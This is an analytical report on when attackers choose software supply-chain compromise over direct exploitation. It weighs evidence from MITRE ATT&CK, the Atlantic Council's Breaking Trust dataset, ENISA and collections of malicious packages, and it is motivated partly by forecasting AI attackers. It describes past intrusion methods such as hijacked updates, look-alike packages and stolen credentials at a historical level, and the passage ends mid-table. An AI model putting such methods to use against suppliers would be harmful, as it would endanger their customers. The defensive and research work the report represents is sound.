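# When attackers choose supply-chain compromise over direct exploitation: the empirical record

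## Ways into a network, and what an attacker's choice can show

Supply-chain compromise is a cyberattack in which an intruder tampers with a supplier's software, updates or packages, so that every organisation that installs them also installs the intruder's code. In direct exploitation, the more familiar method, the intruder breaks in through a software vulnerability in the target's own systems. Either method gives the intruder a foothold in a network, from which they can spy, steal, extort or destroy.

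Attackers have used both supply-chain compromise and direct exploitation for years, and a good deal of evidence about their choices is public. Security firms publish statistics on the break-ins they investigate, researchers catalogue attacks on suppliers, and governments have published accounts of particular campaigns. Someone forecasting how a capable AI attacker would get into a network may well start from this evidence. Its usefulness depends on what the forecaster counts and how much an outsider can infer from an attacker's choice.

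### Five routes

Investigators call the way an intruder first got in the *initial access vector*. Many of them take their terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that MITRE, an American non-profit, compiles from published accounts of real intrusions. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research programme that MITRE runs, lists ten initial-access techniques from the catalogue, including physical ones such as using an infected USB stick. Five of the ten are enough to compare attacks through suppliers with direct break-ins.

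Vulnerability exploitation, as defined in MITRE ATT&CK's *Exploit Public-Facing Application* (2018, last revised May 2026), covers any weakness in an internet-facing system, whether a bug, a temporary glitch or a misconfiguration. The system may be a web server, a database, or an appliance at the edge of a company's network that cannot run strong defensive software of its own. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before a fix exists, and an n-day is one they exploit after the fix or the flaw has become public. In 2024 intruders used a zero-day in Versa Director, a product for managing networks. The ransomware group Storm-0501 has used n-days in Citrix, Zoho and Adobe products, which work only against customers who have not yet fixed the flaw. In all these cases the flaw was in the product the vendor meant to ship, whereas in a supply-chain compromise the vendor ships something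 an intruder has altered. Some published totals ignore this distinction and come out much larger as a result.

An intruder with a working username and password doesn't need a vulnerability. According to MITRE ATT&CK's *Trusted Relationship* (2018), the group Void Manticore has relied largely on compromised VPN accounts, which staff use to reach an office network from outside. A stolen login gives the intruder the same access as its owner until somebody changes the password. An attacker who tampers with a software update needs no login at the organisations that receive it, because their own administrators install the code, often with high privileges.

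Phishing gets a person to do part of the intruder's work, such as opening an attachment or typing a password into a fake login page. An accounts clerk who opens an invoice from a stranger has made a mistake that better training or a better mail filter might have prevented. An administrator who installs a tampered update from a regular supplier, however, has done what security manuals recommend.

Third-party compromise is the route most easily confused with the supplier route. The intruder uses access to one organisation to enter another, and need not alter any software. The third party may be an IT contractor, a security provider, or the firm that maintains the heating or the lifts. In one of MITRE ATT&CK's examples, the group Polonium used credentials from an IT company against that company's customers, including a law firm and an aviation company. The Russian group APT28 entered the network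 of the Democratic Party's congressional campaign committee and, from there, that of the Democratic National Committee. Each additional victim takes more work because the intruder has to go through each connection in turn, whereas tampered software spreads to the supplier's customers by itself.

MITRE ATT&CK's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2018) defines supply-chain compromise as manipulation of a product or its delivery at any point before the customer receives it. This includes tampering with developer tools, source code or update mechanisms, and intercepting shipments in the post. The software cases are the alternatives to direct exploitation. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, uses a narrower test for these in its dataset *Breaking Trust*. An attacker must have accessed and edited software somewhere in its development chain, inserting malicious code to compromise a target further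 along.

The best-known supply-chain compromise is that of SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion product large organisations use to monitor their networks. About 18,000 customers, including government agencies, downloaded an infected version, as Ladisa, Plate and colleagues (2022) note in *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains*. Their paper covers open-source software, which developers install from package registries, public stores such as npm and PyPI. When a developer installs a package, the installation tool automatically fetches the dozens or hundreds of other packages that package depends on. Ladisa and colleagues collected 107 distinct ways of getting malicious code into this system and linked them to 94 real incidents. They also infer, from attackers' usual aims, that a project becomes more attractive as its user base grows. This is plausible, but a popular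 package also has more people looking at it, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden may prefer one with fewer users.

Attackers who compromise a supply chain can partly control whom they affect by working in two stages. Every recipient gets the first-stage code, but the attacker sends the second-stage code only to chosen victims. MITRE ATT&CK describes this pattern of wide distribution and narrow follow-up. It also describes "second-order" compromises, in which the intruder uses access from one tampered product to tamper with another. Attackers give up most of the control that a second stage provides if they release a worm into a package registry, because a worm is malicious code that spreads itself without further action by its author.

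An attacker can use more than one of these routes. Sandworm, a Russian military-intelligence group, has placed tampered installers on forums, exploited mail servers, and used a dedicated network link from one victim to enter another. The SolarWinds intruders, whom MITRE ATT&CK identifies as the Russian group APT29, also used an ordinary exploit against a Microsoft Exchange server to get back into one network, and entered others through accounts at cloud resellers. A supplier compromise also usually involves an earlier break-in, since the attacker first has to get into the supplier, or at least into an account that can publish the supplier's code. An investigator who records one vector per incident must choose between that break-in and the supplier compromise.

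### Operations, attackers and victims

People who disagree about whether supply-chain attacks are common are often answering different questions: what share of attackers' operations use the route, who uses it (many groups or a few, spies or criminals), and how many victims it yields. The answers can differ widely because of reach, the number of organisations or machines that one operation gives the attacker access to.

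Supplier compromise can account for a small share of operations but a large share of victims. In a hypothetical year, attackers carry out 100 operations. In 98 of them they break directly into one organisation each. In the other two they compromise a supplier, and each time the tampered software infects 500 organisations. Supplier compromise then makes up 2% of operations but 1,000 of the 1,098 victims, or about 91%.

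Now suppose the attackers send a second stage to only five of the 500 organisations each time. Selectivity, the number of second-stage victims divided by the number of first-stage infections, is then 1%. If "victim" means an organisation the attacker went on to work inside, the supplier route produced 10 of the 108 victims.

| | Operations | Organisations infected or entered | Organisations the attacker worked inside |
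|---|---|---|---|
| Direct break-ins | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Supplier compromises | 2 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Supplier share | 2% | 91% | 9% |

All three percentages are arithmetically correct, so a newspaper could report the middle one while a sceptic reports the first. The example also overstates the reach of supplier compromise relative to direct exploitation, because it gives each direct operation a single victim, when an exploit for a widely installed product can open thousands of networks.

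Suppose also that 40 groups were active that year, and that one of them carried out the two supplier compromises and eight of the direct break-ins. Then 2.5% of groups used the supplier route, but it made up a fifth of that group's operations. A forecaster who relied on the 2% figure to predict the group's next operation would badly underestimate the chance of another supplier compromise.

This answer is also the most fragile, because it depends on attribution, the judgement of who carried out an attack. According to the codebook for the Atlantic Council dataset, the fields for the attacker's name and type often contain "best guesses", and the compilers entered the date of discovery when nobody could establish when an attack began. With only two supplier compromises in the year, one wrong guess about a culprit could make one group look like two.

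### When a choice reveals a preference

Even perfect counts would not explain why attackers chose as they did. Attackers use direct exploitation far more often than supply-chain compromise, but that alone does not establish that they prefer it. Economists call inferring preferences from choices "revealed preference", and they have argued for more than eighty years about the conditions under which it is valid.

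In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by what people choose, without any reference to their states of mind. Economists have largely not followed him that far, as Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, but his method survives, and they set it out in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Preferences*. The observer records what somebody bought and at what prices, takes the total spent as the buyer's budget, and uses the prices to work out what else the buyer could have afforded. The observer then concludes that the buyer ranks the chosen bundle at least as high as every other affordable bundle. In symbols, if the buyer chooses bundle X at prices P, then X ranks at least as high as Y for every Y such that P·X ≥ P·Y.

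A shopper with £12 buys four coffees at £3 each. Tea costs £2, so she could have bought six teas, and her choice shows that she likes four coffees at least as much as six teas. If tea also cost £3, she might still buy four coffees, but this would show nothing about how she ranks them against six teas, because she could not afford six teas. The method also works only if her choices are consistent. If she takes coffee when she could have had tea, and on another day takes that tea when she could have had the same coffee, an observer cannot construct a ranking from her choices. Economists call this requirement the weak axiom of revealed preference.

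To infer a preference from a choice, an observer has to know the options and what each would have required, and has to assume that the chooser's goal did not change in the meantime. The philosopher Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, adds that the chooser must know the options too. Someone may pick the second-best option in the mistaken belief that the best is unavailable, and he concludes that without information about beliefs "there is no way to infer preferences from choices". Not everyone accepts his case against revealed preference theory, and his paper is partly a reply to Johanna Thoma's defence of it. His most important objection for attack statistics is simpler. If preferring something just means choosing it, then "they chose it because they preferred it" explains nothing. A claim that attackers prefer direct exploitation, based only on the fact that they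 mostly do it, therefore just restates how often they do it.

Records of attacks list what an attacker did, but almost never what else the attacker could have done at the time. An intruder who exploited a firewall may have had no way into any of the target's suppliers. An intruder who went through a supplier may have tried the firewall first and failed, or may have been targeting a thousand organisations with different firewalls. Without knowing whether another route was available, we can't tell whether the attacker preferred the one they used. Outsiders also see only the attacks that somebody discovered, so a route that is hard to detect will look less common than it is.

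The evidence is weaker on what each route demands of an attacker. Some exploit prices are public, but there is no price list for supplier compromises. Outsiders have to estimate the larger demands, such as skilled people's time, months of waiting and the risk of exposure.

One group may come close to having a stable goal over a short period, but a table that pools ransomware crews with intelligence services combines attackers with different goals. A crew that will extort anybody and a service that wants one ministry's email choose their routes for different reasons, so their combined totals don't show the preference of any particular attacker. Even a single operation can look inconsistent. The SolarWinds intruders used an Exchange exploit to get back into a network they had already been in, which is a different problem from getting in unnoticed the first time.

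Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry distinguishes agents that have preferences as states of mind from those that do not, such as institutions and machines. An observer can reconstruct a ranking from the behaviour of an agent of the second kind, but should not claim to have found what it wants. A hacking unit is an institution, and its route into a network may reflect which team was free or what tools the previous operation left behind, rather than a preference.

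An attacker's choice may also fail to show which method would serve it best. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) lists five factors that can separate what people choose from what would serve their interests. Three of them fit intruders well: complexity, limited personal experience, and passive choice, which is sticking with the default. A crew that has always bought stolen passwords and has never compromised a supplier may be missing a more profitable method. If so, its record reflects its habits and skills, and an attacker with different skills would have little reason to copy it when facing the same target.

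A group that has compromised a supplier evidently had that route open and thought it worth the effort at least once, which can't be assumed of a group that has never tried. Groups that have used both supply-chain compromise and direct exploitation are more informative, especially if they did so in the same period and against similar targets. An observer can be fairly sure that these groups had both options, so their choice in a particular case is some evidence of the advantages they saw in it.

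## The Breaking Trust dataset: who attacked software suppliers, and whom they were after

To find groups that have both compromised suppliers and broken in directly, a researcher first needs a list of supplier compromises and who carried out each one. The Atlantic Council has been building one since it launched the Breaking Trust project in autumn 2019. Its figures for individual states come from the project's first report, which Trey Herr, June Lee, William Loomis and Stewart Scott published in July 2020.

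### What counts as an entry

Breaking Trust draws on a manual web search for news articles, company write-ups and researchers' accounts of incidents over the previous ten years. It therefore could not include incidents that nobody noticed or that victims reported only in private.

Breaking Trust classifies every entry as either an attack, in the Atlantic Council's narrow sense, or a disclosure, meaning the announcement of a flaw that could have made such an attack possible. Disclosures include only flaws that would let an intruder inject malicious code, and exclude those that would only make an existing attack worse. If a disclosure came alongside an attack already under way, Breaking Trust records an attack.

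One of the flaws the Atlantic Council describes was in the firmware of Avaya desk phones. Researchers at the security firm McAfee found it in August 2019, and as many as 90% of Fortune 500 companies may have had the vulnerable phones. The dataset counts a flaw like this as one entry, the same as NotPetya, the 2017 Russian attack that caused more than $10 billion in damage.

Breaking Trust lists the altered code, its owner and the final target for each incident. The "attack vector" is how the attacker changed the code undetected, for example by getting into a developer's account or stealing a code-signing certificate, the credential that lets a computer check who published a program. The "distribution vector" is how the altered code reached its victims, such as through a hijacked update, an app store, an open-source package, or a service provider that installed the code for its customers.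 Other fields cover the effect on the target, from unwanted advertising to physical damage, and the type of attacker (state, criminal, other or unknown).

An entry can have several values in one field, so percentages from the dataset can add up to more than 100. The codebook has no field for the number of victims or for who received a second stage. The closest field rates how easily the malware reaches a target on a five-point scale, from needing physical access to spreading as a worm. Readers have to look at individual cases to judge an operation's reach or selectivity.

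### Three editions and a set of slides

The Council has published three editions of the dataset, and *Software supply chain security* (Loomis, Scott and colleagues, 2023) lists them with their totals. Between the first two, Herr presented an interim count at Enigma, a security conference, and the slides include some figures that help in interpreting the other counts.

| Version | Entries | Attacks | Disclosures | State attacks |
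|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 edition | 115 | 82 | 33 | 27 |
| Enigma slides, 2021 | 139 | 103 | 36 | at least 30 |
| 2021 edition | 161 | 117 | 44 | at least 32 |
| 2023 edition | 250 | 168 | 82 | – |

The bottom row has no figure for states because the page for the 2023 edition gives only the totals, and readers have to filter an interactive dashboard for the rest. In July 2026 that page still listed the 2023 edition, dated 27 September, as the newest, so the dataset omits the last three years, including the npm worms that began in 2025.

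Of the dataset's 250 entries, 82 are disclosures of flaws and only 168 are attacks, so citing "250 supply-chain attacks" overstates the number by almost half. Disclosures have also become a larger share of new entries, rising from 11 of the 46 that the compilers added between the 2020 and 2021 editions to 38 of the 89 they added between 2021 and 2023. The total more than doubled in three years, partly because the compilers recorded more flaws.

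The Atlantic Council's dataset page, *Software supply chain security* (2020), lists 72 disclosures for 2023, while a copy on the site of its Digital Forensic Research Lab, DFRLab's *Software Supply Chain Security*, lists 82. Only 82 fits the stated total of 250, so 72 is probably a typing error. The project overview, the Atlantic Council's *Software supply chain insecurity*, still describes the 161-entry edition as the current dataset.

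### Which states, and how many attacks each

In 2020 the Atlantic Council counted 27 state attacks and described them as almost a quarter of the dataset. They are 23% of all 115 entries, but some of those entries are disclosures, which have no attacker. The 27 state attacks are 33% of the 82 attacks.

Breaking Trust gives totals for China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, which add up to 18. It describes cases for the other states but doesn't total them. The table below shows a count of those cases.

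| State | Attacks in the 2020 edition | Targets or cases |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 | Eight aimed at companies and their users |
| Russia | 5 | Three aimed at the energy sector |
| United States | 3 | Stuxnet (with Israel) and two operations by the Equation Group |
| North Korea | 1 | South Korean government websites |
| Iran | 1 | Industrial-control companies, especially in energy |
| India | 1 | Users of three malicious Android apps |
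| Egypt | 1 | Egyptian human-rights activists |
| Vietnam | 1 | Users of fake browser-cleaning apps |
| No state named | 3 | Duqu, Flame and a 2012 break-in at Adobe |

The rows add up to 27 only if the last one is included. *Breaking Trust* attributes Duqu, Flame and the Adobe case to states because the attacks were sophisticated and narrowly targeted, although nobody had tied them to a particular government. That is a reasonable guess, but it accounts for three of the 27 state attacks. Several of the other attributions are tentative too. The Council calls the Iranian one weak and the North Korean one likely.

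In the 2021 edition, the number of attacks attributed to states rose to "at least 32", while the total number of attacks rose from 82 to 117. States therefore accounted for about 27% of attacks, down from 33%, and for only five of the 35 added attacks. Criminals may have carried out a larger share of the newer supplier attacks. Attribution may also take time, leaving recent attacks listed as "unknown" until an investigator or a government names the attacker. We can't distinguish between these explanations from the totals alone.

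The Atlantic Council's *Deep impact*, a later web page, also gives 27 rather than 32. Its text repeats the 2020 counts by state, although the page ends with a note about the 161-entry dataset.

### China: updates, and companies as targets

China has the most entries, and its methods vary the least. Eight of its eleven attacks used hijacked updates, in which the intruder sends malware through the system a supplier already uses to update its customers' software. The Atlantic Council found that the altered code was on an update server in most of the eleven. The CCleaner (2017) and ShadowHammer (2018) operations, which researchers have tentatively linked to Chinese groups, both worked through updates.

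Kingslayer, which Breaking Trust dates to 2017, shows why this method suits an intelligence service. The attackers, probably the Chinese group APT31, altered a tool that Windows administrators use to run their networks. The altered version carried a valid signature, and administrators could get it by updating the tool or downloading it afresh. The malware could then install a second package that transferred files and ran commands. The tool's users included universities, military organisations, governments, banks and telecoms companies. One compromise gave the attackers access to the machines of administrators, who have the highest privileges in their organisations.

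Eight of the eleven attacks ultimately targeted companies and their users, and all eleven stole data or could have. The Council connects this with American complaints about Chinese industrial espionage. The evidence fits that reading, but it would also fit an intelligence service seeking government secrets through commercial software, since most software suppliers and most of their customers are companies.

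Two of the Council's other inferences are weaker. It notes that Chinese attacks peaked in 2017 and suggests that the Trump administration's hostile moves against China in its first year may have influenced the timing. With eleven attacks spread over about a decade, a cluster in one year could easily be chance, or could reflect which cases security firms uncovered. The Council also infers from its earliest Chinese case, in 2011, that China began attacking suppliers before other states did. That is hard to reconcile with its inclusion of Stuxnet, the sabotage program discovered in 2010 that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges.

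### Russia: several ways in at once

In four of the five Russian attacks, the intruders got into an account that could edit a third-party application and added their code to the application. All five attacks used more than one means of distribution. The Atlantic Council lists hijacked updates, a worm, phishing and infected hardware among the methods.

Three of the five targeted the energy sector. In the Dragonfly 2.0 campaign, from 2015 to 2017, intruders entered the networks of more than twenty energy companies in the United States and Europe. They sent phishing emails (including invitations to New Year's Eve parties), compromised websites that their targets visited, and offered fake updates to Adobe's Flash Player. At several American firms they reached the controls that engineers use to operate circuit breakers. In the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, which left 225,000 customers without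 electricity, the attackers combined phishing, stolen passwords, tampered firmware and a flood of calls to the companies' call centres.

The supplier route was one method among several in these campaigns, and a stricter dataset might not count either of them as a supply-chain compromise. They are still evidence of how attackers choose a route. The Dragonfly group seems to have used whichever route worked at a given company, so recording its campaign as "Russia chose the supplier route" leaves out the other routes it chose alongside that one.

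### The other states

The dataset's one North Korean entry dates from June 2013. Attackers tampered with the automatic updates of two South Korean file-sharing services and used the infected computers to flood government websites with traffic on 25 June, the anniversary of the North's 1950 invasion. They needed a large number of ordinary computers, and compromising popular consumer software was a faster way to get them than breaking into machines one at a time.

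The dataset attributes one attack to Iran, the Kwampirs campaign of 2020, because its code resembles that of Shamoon, data-wiping malware that a group linked to Iran had used before. The attackers got into software vendors through default passwords, and the vendors then installed infected devices on their customers' networks.

Two of the three American entries belong to the Equation Group, which the Atlantic Council links to the United States. One attack gave access to database servers and to the login system for SWIFT, the network banks use to send payment messages. The other put malicious firmware on the hard drives of about 500 machines. *Breaking Trust* argues that legal review sets American operations apart from those of most other states on the list, but adds that the difference is less clear where governments ignore the law. This judgement about legitimacy has no bearing on which route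 the attackers took.

India, Egypt and Vietnam appear in the dataset because attackers linked to them uploaded their own malicious apps to Google's official app store. The Egyptian campaign led to about 5,000 downloads. These attackers did not have to break into a supplier, so their campaigns provide little evidence about a government's willingness to spend months inside a software company.

### Intended targets and accidental ones

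The dataset has a field for the "downstream target", defined as the end-target of the attack. Investigators usually have to infer this from who was infected, but the victims may not be the intended targets. In January 2014, staff at Japan's Monju nuclear reactor noticed suspicious activity on a control-room computer after somebody had installed an infected update to GOM Player, a free video player popular in Asia. The attackers gained access to more than 40,000 internal emails. The Atlantic Council thinks that Monju was probably not an intended target and was caught in an attack on the media player.

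An analyst who knew only the victim would conclude that someone had chosen to compromise a supplier to get into a nuclear plant. It is safer to infer motives from victims when the attacker singled out particular victims, such as by sending them second-stage malware, or when many victims have something in common that the software's ordinary users do not. The energy companies hit in the Dragonfly campaign support such an inference because the attackers also sent phishing emails to that industry.

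### Updates, app stores and open-source packages

In the Atlantic Council's summary of the 2020 edition, reposted in Schneier's *Survey of Supply Chain Attacks* (2020), 27% of cases targeted software updates and 22% targeted app stores. The summary has no percentage for open-source software, but the full report breaks down its 115 entries by the type of code affected, and 25 (about 22%) involved open-source code. Ordinary closed-source applications from outside vendors were the largest group, with 47 entries (41%). Another 24 (21%) involved apps that the attackers had written themselves.

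The share for updates hardly changed in later versions, at 26% in the Atlantic Council's Enigma slides and 25% in the slides for the 2021 edition. The share for app stores appears to rise from 22% to 25% and then slip to 24%, but the later figures also include developer tools. Herr illustrated this wider category with SimBad, in which attackers offered app developers an advertising kit containing hidden malicious code. The developers unknowingly built it into 206 Android apps, mostly games, that were downloaded about 150 million times.

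All these percentages probably describe the dataset's entries, not just its attacks. The 2020 summary refers to "these attacks", but the Enigma slides give the same two shares as percentages of total incidents, and the 2020 report sometimes uses "attacks" for all 115 entries. Some of the 25 open-source entries are therefore likely to be flaws that nobody is known to have exploited.

According to the Atlantic Council, states or extremely capable groups carried out most of the update hijackings, while criminals carried out most of the attacks on open-source packages and app stores. Part of the reason is that sending malware through a vendor's update system generally requires the vendor's certificate or a developer's account. In the 2020 report's table of attack vectors paired with distribution vectors, 22 of the 35 pairings for hijacked updates involve one or the other. An attacker needs neither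 to publish a package whose name resembles a popular one, and in eight of the nine pairings for this method, the code was unsigned or the attackers had signed it themselves.

The criminal cases look correspondingly simple. In February 2020, somebody used two accounts to upload more than 700 packages to the registry for the Ruby programming language, with names close to those of real packages. Developers downloaded them more than 100,000 times, and the code redirected Bitcoin payments to the attackers. In 2019, somebody inserted a backdoor into a Ruby package that checks password strength, and one developer reviewing the code noticed the change after about 500 downloads. ExpensiveWall, Android malware hidden in more than 50 apps, signed people up for paid services without their consent. People downloaded the apps between one million and 4.2 million times before Google removed them.

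These criminals earned money from anyone who installed the code, so they benefited from every extra download, whereas for a spy an extra download mostly adds to the risk of discovery.

### What the counts can support

In a note to the 2020 report, the Atlantic Council calls its sample "consistent but not random", draws no conclusions about how frequent attacks are, and claims no statistical significance. The number of incidents is a lower bound. The Council expects the dataset to undercount attacks on certain high-value targets. It also expects an undercount of attacks by developing countries, because security researchers have traditionally concentrated on China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

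The main text is less careful than the note. It calls supply-chain attacks "popular" and refers to their "sustained growth", both claims about frequency. The list was longer in 2023 than in 2020, which may be because attacks had become more common. But reporters and security firms may also have started looking harder after the SolarWinds case became public in December 2020, or the compilers may have found older incidents that they missed the first time.

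The larger problem for studying how attackers choose is that the dataset has no comparison group. It was designed as a list of supplier attacks, so apart from some doubtful entries it leaves out intrusions through stolen passwords, exploited firewalls and ordinary phishing. If Chinese state groups carried out 110 intrusions over the decade, their eleven supplier attacks would be 10% of the total. If they carried out 1,100, the share would be 1%, but the dataset would be the same. It therefore can't be used to estimate how often attackers preferred the supplier route when they could have broken in directly, and adding more supplier attacks wouldn't change that.

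The dataset can describe how states that attacked suppliers did so and against whom, but the numbers are small. Three of the five Russian cases involved the energy sector. If those cases were a random sample, the 95% interval for the true share would run from about 23% to 88%. Eight of the eleven Chinese cases were update hijackings, for which the same interval would be about 43% to 90%. The sample isn't random, so the real uncertainty is greater. The Chinese pattern is the firmer of the two, because a method is easier to establish from forensic evidence than a motive.

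Uneven detection may also distort the split between states and criminals. The Atlantic Council notes that people generally discovered attacks on open-source packages quickly, whereas a state that hijacks an update to spy on a few organisations has strong reason to avoid detection, and some such operations may still be running. The dataset would then understate the state share. But journalists and security firms give more attention to state operations than to fake Ruby packages, which would inflate it. The dataset offers no way to tell which effect is larger.

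The Breaking Trust dataset is most useful here as a list of attackers to look up in other sources. It links Sandworm, for example, to NotPetya and an attack on Android phones, and a researcher could compare those operations with the group's direct attacks on mail servers. Other attributions are less certain, such as Kingslayer, for which the Atlantic Council names APT31 only as the likely culprit.

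## ENISA's 24 attacks and the academic collections of malicious packages

*Breaking Trust* covers a decade or more and mixes flaws with attacks. In July 2021 ENISA (2021), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published *Threat Landscape for Supply Chain Attacks*, a narrower study of attacks that came to light between January 2020 and early July 2021. It lists 24, eight of them from 2020. Academic researchers have collected thousands of malicious open-source packages. Their collections hardly overlap with ENISA's list, and the two kinds of source give very different impressions of who attacks suppliers.

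### Two break-ins in every attack

ENISA counts a case as a supply-chain attack only if the attackers targeted both a supplier and, through it, a customer. It describes each case under four headings: how the attackers got into the supplier, what they tampered with or took there, how they got from the supplier to the customer, and what they wanted from the customer.

Codecov, which sells tools for testing software, accidentally left working credentials in a published file. Attackers found them and used them to alter a script that customers run. The altered script sent the customers' credentials to the attackers, who used them to read the customers' source code. ENISA classifies the attack on Codecov as exploiting a configuration vulnerability to target its code, and the attack on its customers as abusing a trusted relationship to target their software.

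In 66% of the 24 cases the attackers targeted the supplier's code, in 20% data that the supplier held, and in 12% its processes, such as updates or certificate signing. To reach customers, 62% of the attacks exploited trust in the supplier and 62% used malware, with some overlap because a tampered update does both. The malware figure covers only the attacks on customers, not the earlier attacks on suppliers. The attackers' final target was customer data in 58% of cases and money in only 8%.

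Some of the 24 cases involve no tampering with software, so they are not supply-chain compromises in the narrow sense. One is a third-party compromise at Verkada, which sells internet-connected security cameras. Intruders used credentials allegedly found online to view footage from more than 150,000 cameras in schools, jails, hospitals and Tesla factories.

### Who carried out the 24 attacks

ENISA's summary attributes about 50% of the attacks to advanced persistent threat (APT) groups and describes about 42% as unattributed. But the study's table of cases names a group for 13 attacks and leaves 11 blank, which would make 46% unattributed.

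ENISA attributes half of the attacks to APT groups, a term it uses for targeted, long-running intrusions whether or not a state is behind them. Based on the governments that researchers usually link to the named groups, ten of the 13 attributed attacks were state-linked (five Chinese, three Russian and two North Korean). Two were criminal, including the ransomware gang REvil's attack through the IT-management company Kaseya, and a hacktivist group claimed the Verkada break-in. State-linked groups account for 77% of the attributed attacks but 42% of all 24.

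Even the ten cases are not equally solid. All three Russian cases belong to APT29. One is SolarWinds, and another, at the email-security company Mimecast, reportedly began with it, in which case the table counts one operation twice. The table also lists APT41, a Chinese group, for the attack on SITA, which runs passenger systems for airlines. A security company had blamed APT41 for an intrusion at Air India, a SITA customer, and the two were linked by a computer inside the airline named SITASERVER4. ENISA acknowledges that nobody knew how the attackers got into SITA, or whether they had reached Air India through it.

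Seven of the ten state-linked attacks had what ENISA calls a regional impact, compared with six of the other 14. The suppliers included Vietnam's government certification authority and the website of Myanmar's president. An attacker who compromises a supplier like these has already narrowed the victims to one country, and so has less need of a second stage that selects targets than one who compromises a product sold worldwide. ENISA describes the difference as a slight preference for regional targets, but with only ten state-linked cases it could be chance, and the regional label also covers attacks that affected only a handful of people.

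### How the attackers got into the supplier

In 66% of the cases, the supplier did not know how the attackers had got in, or did not disclose it. Fewer than 9% of customers did not know how they had been compromised. Since 83% of the suppliers were technology companies, ENISA suspects either poor security or an unwillingness to share the details. Some of the causes listed for the remaining third are also uncertain. For SolarWinds, ENISA lists a software vulnerability, password guessing and social engineering, because investigators still considered all three possible.

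This gap weakens any claim about why attackers went through suppliers. ENISA concludes that attackers prefer suppliers because direct attacks on well-protected organisations have become more expensive. Testing that requires comparing the cost of breaking into the supplier with the cost of breaking into the target, and the first is unknown for about 16 of the 24 cases. If the intruders used a zero-day, they used a valuable exploit on the supplier that they might have used on the target itself. If they found a password online, the supplier route took almost no effort, and they may have picked that supplier only because they had its password. Like Breaking Trust, the study has no direct attacks for comparison, so its conclusion is only a hypothesis.

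*A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises*, by a professional open-source maintainer, sorts 18 compromises by how the attacker first gained access, and only three of the classifications are guesses. Five compromises began with phishing, and another five with the abuse of automated workflows that ran with a project's privileges while handling material from strangers. Neither method necessarily requires a zero-day. But we can't infer from the survey how the attackers in ENISA's unexplained cases got in, because open-source projects do much of their work in public, where outsiders can reconstruct what went wrong, and a company like SITA does not.

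### In-Q-Tel's catalogue

In-Q-Tel is a non-profit investment firm that works with American intelligence agencies. Its research arm, IQT Labs, published *Software Supply Chain Compromises* (2020), a list with one entry for each publicly reported compromise. The compilers sorted the list by report date because no other sortable field was complete. IQT Labs invited outsiders to add cases and correct mistakes, but the list was last updated in September 2022. In *Counting Broken Links*, Geer, Tozer and Meyers (2020) used public reporting on cyberattacks to assess the extent of supply-chain attacks.

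In *SoK*, a survey of defences, Abu Ishgair, Cardenas and colleagues (2024) analysed the list's 183 incidents. They chose this list because it records the point of compromise and covers several kinds of attack, whereas other collections consist of malware samples. They classified each incident by the parts of the supply chain it affected, so one incident could fall into several classes. In 82% of incidents, attackers compromised the software itself, often through malicious packages or hijacked dependencies. In 26%, attackers compromised the tools and services that developers use to build software. About 36% included a failure to protect the credentials or accounts of the people involved.

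That last figure partly fills the gap in ENISA's data, since it suggests that attackers often use a legitimate user's access, but it does not show how they obtained that access. Abu Ishgair and colleagues examined whether defences match real attacks, and they sorted the incidents by the weakness involved, not by the attacker.

### Packages as the unit of counting

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of 174 malicious packages from November 2015 to November 2019. The team identified 469 malicious packages through a vulnerability database, security advisories and research blogs, excluding another 59 that researchers had published as demonstrations. Registries delete malicious packages once someone reports them, so the team searched mirrors and archives for surviving copies and kept only packages whose code it could recover. It recovered 90%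 of the Ruby packages but only 29% of those from npm, the JavaScript registry, so npm's share fell from 80% of the packages identified to 63% of the collection.

Of the 174 packages, 61% imitated the name of an existing package. The next most common method was to infect a package that people already used, and in most of those cases Ohm and colleagues could not determine how the attacker had done it. ENISA had the same difficulty a year later with a quite different set of cases.

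A count of packages is also a poor guide to the number of operations. Ohm and colleagues grouped packages that shared malicious code or depended on one another, and 157 of the 174 fell into 21 clusters. If each cluster was one campaign, the collection contains at most 38 operations. The largest cluster has 36 packages, published in July and August 2017 in two bursts of half an hour or less. The compromise of event-stream, a package with about 1.5 million downloads a week, takes up two entries. The attacker asked the original developer to hand over the project, then added code that became active only inside one particular application. That operation was far more selective than the 36 look-alikes, but a count of packages gives it an eighteenth of the weight.

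Later collections are much larger, and the same problem is worse in them. *An Analysis of Malicious Packages in Open-Source Software in the Wild* (2024) sorts an earlier set of 2,915 malicious packages from PyPI, the Python registry, into 25 groups of similar code. These groups are also an imperfect measure of campaigns, because criminals copy from one another and one attacker may write several kinds of malware. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) covers 4,456 malicious packages and notes that nearly 200 look-alikes appeared on PyPI in one day in March 2024. *Unveiling Malicious Logic* (2025) cites a PyPI collection of 10,823 versions of 9,503 packages, so counting versions instead of packages raises the total by 14%.

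Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, removed about a third of the 9,551 npm package versions they had gathered from five academic collections and from advisories, all listed as malicious. They first removed 262 duplicates and 1,502 empty placeholders, which npm leaves behind when it deletes a malicious package. Three specialists reviewed the other 7,787 and rejected 1,367 as not malicious, which left 6,420 versions of 4,286 packages.

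About 80% of the malware in Guo and colleagues' set makes no attempt to evade detection, which they attribute to npm not requiring scans before publication. The share may also be high because well-hidden packages have gone undetected and so are missing from the collection.

The newest collection, in *Autonomous OSS Threat Detection via Taxonomy-Aligned LLMs* (2026), again covers incidents. It contains 999 from 2018 to 2026, each checked by hand against its source. Some of those sources are advisories about unsafe build workflows, which describe a flaw but don't normally establish that anyone exploited it. The total may therefore include some vulnerability disclosures as well as attacks, as the Atlantic Council's does.

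### Why the lists show different attackers

| Collection | One entry is | Entries | Where the entries come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA | An attack on a supplier and its customers | 24 | Public reports, many by security companies |
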